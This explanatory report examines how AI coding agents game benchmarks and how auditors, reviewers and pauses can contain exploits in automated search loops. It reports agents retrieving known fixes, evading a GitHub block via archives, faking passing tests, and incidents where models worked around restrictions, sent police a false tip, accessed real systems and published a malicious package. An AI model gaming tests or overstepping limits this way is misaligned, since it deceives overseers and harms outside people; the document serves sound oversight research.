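*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes how Poolside, a company that develops coding models, found a problem in a training run because one score rose too fast. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, jumped by 20% over a weekend to about 64%, which would have put the model at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much larger ones. The model hadn't improved in the same way on other benchmarks, so the team suspected an exploit.

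The cause was easy to find. SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from real software projects and gives the agent a copy of each project from before the fix, but the copies also contained later history, including the fix itself. The model had learned to search for it. Someone had publicly reported this leak the year before. Poolside removed the later history, then found the same weakness in several other benchmarks and sent corrections to two of their maintainers.

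After explaining the jump, the team kept reading samples of the agents' work and found that the agents had other ways to look for the answers. Some tried to download the original project from GitHub, the site that hosts it. After Poolside blocked GitHub, others searched web archives and collections of published software packages. Not all these attempts succeeded, so checking only the scores would have missed some of them.

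Some cases were hard to classify. On a task to reproduce an image, one agent found a similar program on its author's website and used it for ideas. Good programmers do this too, and Adams and colleagues decided they couldn't dismiss it as cheating. They added a sentence to the prompt forbidding agents from looking up solutions to the specific task. This reduced the cheating but didn't end it, and it gave auditors a clear rule to apply.

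Adams and colleagues now combine manual review with AI reviewers. They also record the agents' network requests and have improved the software that people use to read the runs. They say that even simple improvements like these made it much easier to discover new problems. They still need people to read samples because their AI judges look mainly for exploits that the team already knows about.

An audit by the coding-tool company Cursor suggests that the problem was widespread. Cursor's Naman Jain reports that an AI agent checked the records of successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes, the model had retrieved the known fix rather than working it out. When Cursor removed the code's later history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

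An auditor who finds from the record that a variant cheated still needs to rerun it to learn how much the cheating added to its score, as the two results for Claude Opus 4.8 show. If 63% of its successes involved a retrieved answer, those successes accounted for about 55 points of its score, but the score fell by only 14 in the rerun. By this rough calculation, the model could solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the repair.

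### OpenAI's audits of failed tasks

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, an older test of software repair with 500 problems, because the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI chose the 138 problems its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

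Auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems they reviewed. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular implementation and so rejected other correct solutions. One test, for example, required a function name that the task never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the sample contained only problems that a strong model often failed. It represents about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The other 362 could contain more, but probably at a lower rate.

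The 82 problems are also a reason for caution about human review, because three experts had independently reviewed each one in 2024 specifically to remove flaws like these. The later reviewers may have applied a stricter standard, but it also helped that many runs of a strong model had narrowed their search to problems that were either very hard or broken.

An audit of failures is good at finding tests that reject correct work, but it is likely to miss tests that accept bad work. OpenAI also found a possible problem among GPT-5.2's successes. The model had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, so these problems unintentionally served as canary tasks. In one, the model's reasoning included details from the software's release notes that the task didn't provide, which suggested that it had learned them in training.

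OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter examined models' attempts at the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own opinions before seeing the automatic analysis, which made them less likely to defer to it. They judged 249 tasks, or 34.1% of the benchmark, to be broken. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

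The two reviews differed most on tests that checked too little, so that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the AI-assisted review for 4.1%. This flaw is more dangerous for a search loop than one that only hides good variants, because it rewards bad ones. It also helps explain how the best model could pass 80.3% of the tasks if 34.1% were broken, since it must then have passed at least two-fifths of the broken ones.

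### What prompted the discoveries

Routine audits did not make the first discovery at any of these three companies. Sakana's programs were public, so an outsider was able to try them and found the fault. Poolside's staff noticed an improvement that appeared on only one benchmark, and OpenAI investigated a slowdown. We can't tell from these cases how many faults go unnoticed, since we hear only about the ones someone found.

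Two of the three triggers depend on a score that looks wrong. If the shop's exploit had added two points instead of ten, it would have looked like ordinary progress and prompted no investigation. An outsider can't help if the company never publishes its variants. Operators should therefore audit regularly, even when every score looks reasonable.

Comparing scores across benchmarks, as Poolside's staff did, is an easy way to decide where to start. The shop could likewise compare how much a rewording improves scores on refund emails and on delivery emails. A sudden gain on only one type is a good reason to audit that variant first, though it doesn't prove an exploit, because a new instruction might really help with refunds.

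### After an auditor finds an exploit

Disqualifying the winning variant solves little, because the evaluator will still give a high score to the next variant with the same exploit. If the exploit is common, the runner-up probably has it too. The operators first need to repair the evaluator, which for the shop means deleting the line about the returns desk from its test emails.

Adding a rule to the prompt is less reliable than a human audit. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* tested an instruction against exploiting the test on four versions of an agent based on GPT-5-mini. The number of exploits fell in two versions and rose in the other two, in one case from 50 to 95.

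The operators then need to check the variant's descendants, because a fast search may have built many generations on the exploit by the time a person finishes an audit. The same study found that once an agent had used an exploit, its later attempts tended to copy it, so the reviewers counted new and inherited exploits separately. For one agent based on GPT-5.2, leaving the exploits in would have raised the reported average speed-up from 2.85 to 5.34 times.

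If the operators have saved the earlier versions, they can find where the exploit entered. Gallego did this by going back and scoring the successive winners of three searches on the secret setting. The visible and secret scores rose and fell together until the exploit appeared. After that, the visible score kept rising, while the program became slower than the original on the secret setting or gave wrong answers. If the exploit is never lost once it appears, the operators can test the middle ancestor and then keep halving the range, which takes about five tests for a line of 20 generations. They can then safely restart the search from the last clean ancestor.

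Some variants can pick up an exploit without descending from the variant that had it. Sakana's system showed the model successful programs from other tasks as examples, so an exploit in one program could spread to the search for a program that solves a different task. To test how easily this happens, Hu and colleagues gave AI agents example programs from other tasks, written by a model that had learned to cheat by adding a file that reports failed tests as passed. Claude Opus 4.7 used the trick in 51.5% of its own programs when given three examples and in 84.9% when given ten. GPT-5.5 used it less than 1% of the time, so the risk depends heavily on the model.

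The operators should therefore look for the exploit in every variant that descended from the first one or saw it as an example. An AI reviewer can help, since it now has a specific pattern to look for. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, such reviewers let fewer exploits through but also rejected some genuine solutions.

For that reason, rescoring the affected variants is usually better than deleting them. Descendants may contain real improvements that arose after the exploit, and some may work well without it. Rescoring all 1,000 rewordings on the corrected emails would take the shop two hours. The auditor should then check the new top-ranked candidates, because the repair may have moved a different exploit into first place.

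## Whether the checks keep pace with thousands of variants

A person may need a day to audit a variant, repair the evaluator and check related variants. A search loop can run more than a hundred generations in that time. Whether audits can contain an exploit depends on how many variants people can check, how quickly the exploit spreads, and how long the search runs before the auditors reach a verdict.

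### How many audits it takes

In a hypothetical case, a search scores 10,000 variants a day. Five auditors work eight hours each and spend half an hour on each variant, so they check 80 a day, or 0.8%.

Some variants carry an exploit that lets them leave 105 descendants per generation for every 100 left by the same number of honest variants. The ratio of variants with the exploit to variants without it therefore grows by a factor of 1.05 per generation.

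The auditors choose a share *a* of the variants at random. They recognise the exploit in a share *d* of the cases they see, and remove those variants before they leave descendants. The audits remove a share *ad* of the exploiting variants and none of the honest ones, so each generation the odds change by a factor of

(1 + s)(1 − ad).

The exploit spreads if this factor is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Setting it equal to 1 and solving for *a* gives the threshold

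a = s / ((1 + s)d).

If auditors recognise 80% of cases, which may be optimistic given how often people miss faults, the threshold is 0.05/(1.05 × 0.8), or about 6%. That means 595 audits a day. The auditors can manage 80, which only slows the exploit's growth from 5% to 4.3% per generation.

| Exploit's growth per generation | Share of variants to audit | Audits a day for 10,000 variants | Variants a day that 80 audits can cover |
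|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 124 | 6,460 |
| 5% | 6.0% | 595 | 1,340 |
| 20% | 20.8% | 2,083 | 384 |
| Doubles | 62.5% | 6,250 | 128 |
| Grows tenfold | Over 100% | Impossible | None |

The tenfold exploit would spread even if people audited every variant, because they would miss one in five of the variants that use it, and each of those would leave ten times as many descendants as an honest variant. With a detection rate of 80%, audits that only remove individual variants can't stop an exploit that grows more than fivefold per generation.

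A 5% advantage is small for a loop that selects harshly. The mail-order shop's loop keeps the top tenth of its rewordings. If their scores differed only by chance, with a standard error of 2 points, an exploit worth 0.06 points would have a 5% advantage. An exploit worth 2 points would nearly quadruple each generation while it was rare, and auditors would have to check about 93% of the rewordings to keep it from spreading. Real differences in quality spread the scores more widely and weaken the exploit's advantage, but the shop would still have little room for error.

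### Slowing the search or auditing only parents

The operators could slow the search to about 1,340 variants a day so that 80 audits would cover 6% of them, but they would lose 87% of the throughput that made the search attractive.

They could also audit only the variants that the loop picks as parents, since a variant with no descendants can't pass on an exploit. If the loop keeps one variant in ten, as the shop's does, 10,000 variants yield 1,000 parents, and the threshold falls to 60 audits a day. The five auditors can manage that without slowing the search.

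If the loop allowed only 80 parents a day, the auditors could check all of them, and the exploit's odds would fall by 79% per generation. Choosing so few parents makes selection harsher, which would raise a 5% advantage to about 8% by the same bell-curve calculation, but that hardly matters when people check every parent. The loss of variety may matter more, since the whole population would soon descend from a handful of variants.

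Auditing parents works this well only if the auditors finish before the parents leave descendants.

### The cost of a late verdict

Suppose a generation takes ten minutes and a verdict takes a day. The search runs 144 generations before the verdict arrives. If the odds that a variant carries the exploit grow 5% per generation, they increase by a factor of 1.05¹⁴⁴, or about 1,100, in that time. An exploit that started in one variant in 10,000 would be in about 10% of variants.

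That starting point needs at least 10,000 variants at once, for instance in many loops that exchange variants. A single loop that scores 10,000 variants a day has only about 69 in each ten-minute generation, so one exploiting variant is already 1.4% of the population. After a day, its descendants would make up about 94%, unless they had died out by chance while they were few. This often happens to a new variant with such a small advantage.

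Removing the audited variant a day late achieves nothing, because the search has already replaced it. The operators must also remove its living descendants. If they always do this, and each variant has one parent, the threshold formula still holds on average, because every living variant had one ancestor a day earlier, and that ancestor was as likely to be audited as any other variant. But in a small loop, the whole population may descend from a single variant of the day before, so removing its descendants could leave no variants at all.

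In a hospital whose working practices turn over once a year and whose auditors also visit once a year, a bad practice with the same 5% advantage would grow from 1 in 10,000 to only 1.05 in 10,000 between visits. It would need 144 years to reach 10%. A year is a much longer delay than a day, but it covers one generation instead of 144. To keep their delay to one generation, the auditors of the search would have to deliver their verdicts within ten minutes.

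### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats the exploit's advantage as constant, but in a real search it changes as the other variants improve. The formula also assumes that every descendant inherits the exploit. A language model that rewrites prompts may drop an instruction by accident, and if 5% of rewrites did so, the exploit would stop spreading even without audits. But exploits can also spread to unrelated variants through shared examples, which would raise the threshold.

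The most important assumption is that auditors only remove variants. If they also repair the evaluator, as they should, the exploit stops giving any variant an advantage. The operators then need to find it only once, which takes far fewer audits. Eighty random audits have an even chance of catching an exploit that has reached 1.1% of the variants and are almost certain to catch one that has reached 10%. The 6% threshold matters most for errors that nobody can repair quickly, such as a judge's preference for certain phrases.

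### Selection among research labs

Simulations of how poor methods spread among scientific labs, and whether audits stop them, offer a way to test this reasoning. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models 100 labs that test hypotheses, a tenth of which are true. Each lab has a level of effort between 1 and 100. A lab wrongly confirms 5% of the false hypotheses it tests at an effort of 75, and 67% at an effort of 1. The low-effort lab also works faster, and by the model's formulas it publishes almost nine times as many positive findings.

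At each step, an old lab closes. The most successful of ten randomly chosen labs then founds a replacement that inherits its methods, with occasional small changes. Average effort falls to its lowest possible level, even though no lab cheats or lowers its standards on purpose.

Replication served as the audit. A lab gained one point for a new finding and lost 100 if another lab failed to replicate it. This slowed the decline in effort, but effort still fell to its minimum even when half of all studies were replications. With enough replication, careful labs could do better than careless ones on average. But a few careless labs avoided the penalty by luck, and because they also published more, they became the most successful labs and new labs copied their methods. A loop that keeps only its highest scorers has the same weakness, because flawed variants that escape detection can take the top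 places even if flawed variants do worse on average.

The simulation contained a mistake that went unnoticed for years. One experiment let each lab's replication rate evolve from a starting value of 1%. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes an independent version of the model, which a programmer wrote in another language without first seeing the original code. Comparing the two programs showed that the original always used the starting rate, so the evolved rates had no effect.

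In the corrected version, replications briefly rise to nearly 100% of studies, then decline as careless new research becomes more rewarding. Effort still collapses because labs earn credit for replications whether or not they do them carefully, so selection favours careless labs. The runs with replication fixed at 25% or 50% didn't depend on the faulty line, and Kohrt and colleagues reproduced them. In their *Correction to: 'The natural selection of bad science'* (2023), Smaldino and McElreath acknowledged the error and kept their conclusions. Kohrt and colleagues doubt that a simple code review would have caught the error, so people who audit programs only by reading them may miss similar ones.

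### Reforms that helped in the simulations

Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality*, added random audits of whole labs to the model. With 1.94% of papers audited, 95% of runs avoided the collapse, compared with 0.2% without audits. An audit rate of 1.94% looks much more encouraging than a 6% threshold, but the simulation assumes that auditing a lab makes it and its parent and child labs more careful.

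That response accounts for almost all of the benefit. When the researchers audited 1.35% of papers, the audits succeeded in 71% of runs with the response and 0.4% without it, although the auditors closed about a third of the labs they inspected in both cases. A prompt doesn't become more careful because someone has inspected its parent, so the 0.4% figure is probably the better guide to how well audits would work in a search loop.

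Operators could imitate the response by removing an exploit from a variant's whole family. But when audited labs in the simulation raised their effort too much, they published so much less that careless rivals overtook them, and the success rate fell to 9%. Similarly, a repaired variant loses the exploit's points and must compete with variants that still have them, which is another reason to repair the evaluator. Audits also failed in every run that began with lower effort, so waiting until an exploit is common before starting audits is risky.

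Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) compared ways of awarding research money in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*. A pure lottery did no better than funding the labs with the most publications. But a lottery that excluded labs with a false positive rate of 30% or more cut the share of false findings by 60% in many cases. Very good peer review kept false findings out of journals but did not make the labs any more careful.

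In a search loop, peer review is like filtering the final output, and the funding rule is like choosing which variants may become parents. Choosing the parents is more useful because it changes what the search builds on. Funding rules based on rigour also worked better with small grants, which labs had to renew often, than with large ones, which let an early winner carry on for a long time. By analogy, an audit should approve a variant's line for a limited number of generations. But the funders in the model knew every lab's true false positive rate, and operators have no such measurement.

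These models' assumptions about inheritance and selection fit AI variants well. A program can copy a prompt exactly, so inheritance is more reliable than in a lab, and selection doesn't require intent to cheat. The assumption about credit fits badly, because simulated labs accumulate credit over their lifetimes, while a selection loop can rescore a variant at any time. Operators can also restore an earlier population or change the evaluator overnight, which no science funder can do. The simulations are therefore better evidence of how a flawed score degrades a population than of how hard the damage is to reverse.

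### 123 rounds of work on a robot

There are few detailed records of how much human work a long automated search requires. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) documents a search in which AI agents rewrote the software of a simulated kitchen robot for 123 rounds. The robot's main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. The agents could change the robot's programs and skills and install new models, but only people could change the evaluators, the acceptance tests, and the agents' instructions and memory.

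The agents made 847 proposals over several weeks, and 57 changes to the robot's skills passed the acceptance tests. The robot failed the fridge task in all 486 attempts. Meanwhile, people made 113 repairs to the testing system, about two for every accepted change.

One unusually clear exploit came from a fault in the evaluator, which for much of the run counted an object as reachable if it lay within 0.85 metres of the base of the robot's arm. The agents' software learned to park the robot at almost exactly that distance, even though the arm couldn't reach the object from there. In 276 recorded successes, the distance was between 0.849 and 0.850 metres. Wang doesn't consider this cheating, since the agents did what the evaluator rewarded.

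A round of this search took one to three hours and produced about seven proposals, so people could have read every one. They still had to make almost one repair per round. Slowing a search gives people more time to find an evaluator's faults but doesn't remove them. At the same rate per round, a loop with ten-minute generations would need more than 130 repairs a day. The actual total would probably be much lower, because many generations would run into the same few faults, and sorted emails are easier to score than a robot's movements. Wang's study is also a single run with no comparison group, and the AI models and tests changed during it.

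When agents explained why they had declined to change anything, they often pointed to a real fault in the testing system. An auditor could usefully spend the first half-hour reading these explanations.

### A false tip found after 72 days

Companies with far more resources also find problems late. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test on randomly chosen web pages, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. A filter had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* explains that the test's instructions barred steps such as logging in but didn't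 forbid submitting forms.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended action, including running commands on a server through a software flaw, and rates the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that most of them were "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. A search that rewards finished tasks would tend to favour that habit. As far as Anthropic has disclosed, the test that produced the false tip wasn't a search loop, so there is no sign that later variants inherited the behaviour. At ten minutes per generation, though, a search loop would run more than 10,000 generations in 72 days.

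The time it takes to read records doesn't explain such a long delay. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier review of 141,006 test runs, which the company began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. By 24 July, Anthropic had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude gained access to real organisations' systems.

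Five auditors checking 80 runs a day would have needed almost five years to cover the same records. The evidence went unnoticed for up to three months because nobody searched for it. That review covered only cybersecurity tests, so it wouldn't have found the false tip, which came from a test of ordinary web tasks.

### Ordering the checks by cost

The cheapest checks should cover every variant, and the expensive ones should cover the few that matter most. For the invented search with 10,000 variants a day, a reasonable order would be:

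| Check | Variants a day | Time to a verdict | Response to a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible test and a scan for known exploits | All 10,000 | Seconds to minutes | The program rejects the variant |
| Canary tasks and a second judge with a different job | 1,000 possible parents | Minutes | The variant waits for a person |
| Secret or refreshed test | One to three finalists | Minutes to hours | The operators reject the finalist |
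| Human audit | 80, mostly parents and finalists | Half an hour to a day | The operators repair the evaluator and roll back |

The secret test comes late because each answer leaks information about the test's items, even though the test may take few resources to run. Sixty of the 80 human audits would go to randomly chosen parents, enough to contain a 5% exploit if the verdicts arrive in time. The other 20 would cover alarms, finalists and a sample of rejected variants.

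Early stages can also reject good variants, so their pass marks need to be set carefully. In Wang's study, a proposed change first had to fix at least 60% of the recorded failures of the problem it addressed. Most problems had only one or two recorded failures, so a change that fixed one of two was rejected. The tests rejected 119 proposals that had fixed at least one recorded failure, and for much of the run partial fixes like these never reached the test on new scenes.

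Later stages may add less than they appear to. Between rounds 40 and 65, 22 changes passed although they neither won nor lost any comparisons on new scenes. The old software already did so well on those scenes that the required improvement was zero. The changes had effectively passed on the recorded failures alone, which the agents had already seen. Small comparisons were unreliable too. When Wang reran 36 cases in which the old and new software had given different results, 16 of the differences disappeared.

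### Waiting or rolling back

The safest way to handle a slow verdict is to wait for it. In a loop with five parents per generation, the five auditors can check all the parents in half an hour, so a generation takes 40 minutes instead of ten. If the loop runs only during the auditors' eight-hour day, it completes 12 generations a day instead of 144.

Operators could instead let the search continue provisionally and roll back to the last clean generation if an audit finds an exploit. If one day in ten ended this way, they would lose about a tenth of the search's work, whereas waiting gives up more than nine-tenths of the generations. Rolling back therefore loses much less work when exploits are rare. It becomes less attractive if auditors find an exploit almost every day, or if they miss many and the search keeps building on them.

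A rollback must also cover the search's memory. If the model that writes new variants keeps notes from the discarded generations, it may reintroduce the exploit. Old notes can also block good ideas. In the robotics study, the memory recorded requests for new models as failed attempts even though nobody had tried the models, and the agents then stopped requesting them. Wang recommends recording whether each idea was tested and discarding conclusions that relied on an evaluator that has since changed.

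Rolling back a variant can't undo what it has done outside the search. In one of the July incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Even a half-hour audit could easily have been too late, so actions like this need to be checked before they happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier also checks for unexpected internet access. It probably wouldn't have flagged the false tip, because that test was meant to involve visiting real websites.

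Anthropic has also used pauses. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the July review began, and in October it turned off internet access for all internal tests until its monitoring could reliably catch such behaviour. Pausing a search loop is less disruptive. A 5% exploit takes about 47 generations, or eight hours, to increase its odds tenfold, so one scheduled pause per working shift would limit the damage. Much stronger exploits spread too fast for scheduled pauses to catch, but they usually cause a sudden jump in the score or let one family take over the population. A program can monitor for both and pause the loop immediately.

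### When automatic checks also get faster

These calculations hold the number of human audits fixed, but people no longer have to do most of the checking. AI reviewers get faster and cheaper as the models that write the variants do. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later review thousands of times as large as the one in July.

The threshold formula supports this reply. If an automatic check covers every variant, *a* is 1, and the check needs to catch only a share s/(1 + s) of the exploiting variants in each generation. For a 5% advantage, that is 4.8%, or about one in 21. Even a check that misses most exploiting variants could contain the exploit, because it runs again in every generation.

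But the reviewer must reach that 4.8% on each kind of exploit separately. A reviewer that catches 90% of exploits overall may catch none of a particular kind, and it will then miss that kind in every generation, no matter how fast it runs. Adding more reviewers may not help, because different models often make the same mistakes.

Faster checks also produce more alarms. If an automatic check wrongly flags 1% of honest variants, a search with 10,000 variants a day produces about 100 false alarms a day. Auditing them at half an hour each would take 50 hours, and the five auditors have only 40. If the search and the check both became ten times faster, the same five people would face about 1,000 false alarms a day. Another AI model could sort the alarms first, but it might dismiss the real ones for the same reason that other models missed the exploit. A faster reviewer also doesn't supply new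 secret test items or speed up an experiment that takes hours to run.

Human audits are therefore best used to find the kinds of exploit that automatic checks miss. Once an auditor finds one, the operators can repair the evaluator and add a detector that covers every later variant. People still do much of this repair work. Wang suggests letting agents propose changes to the testing system too, then replaying the recorded decisions to see which ones each change would reverse and why. Wang hasn't yet tried this.
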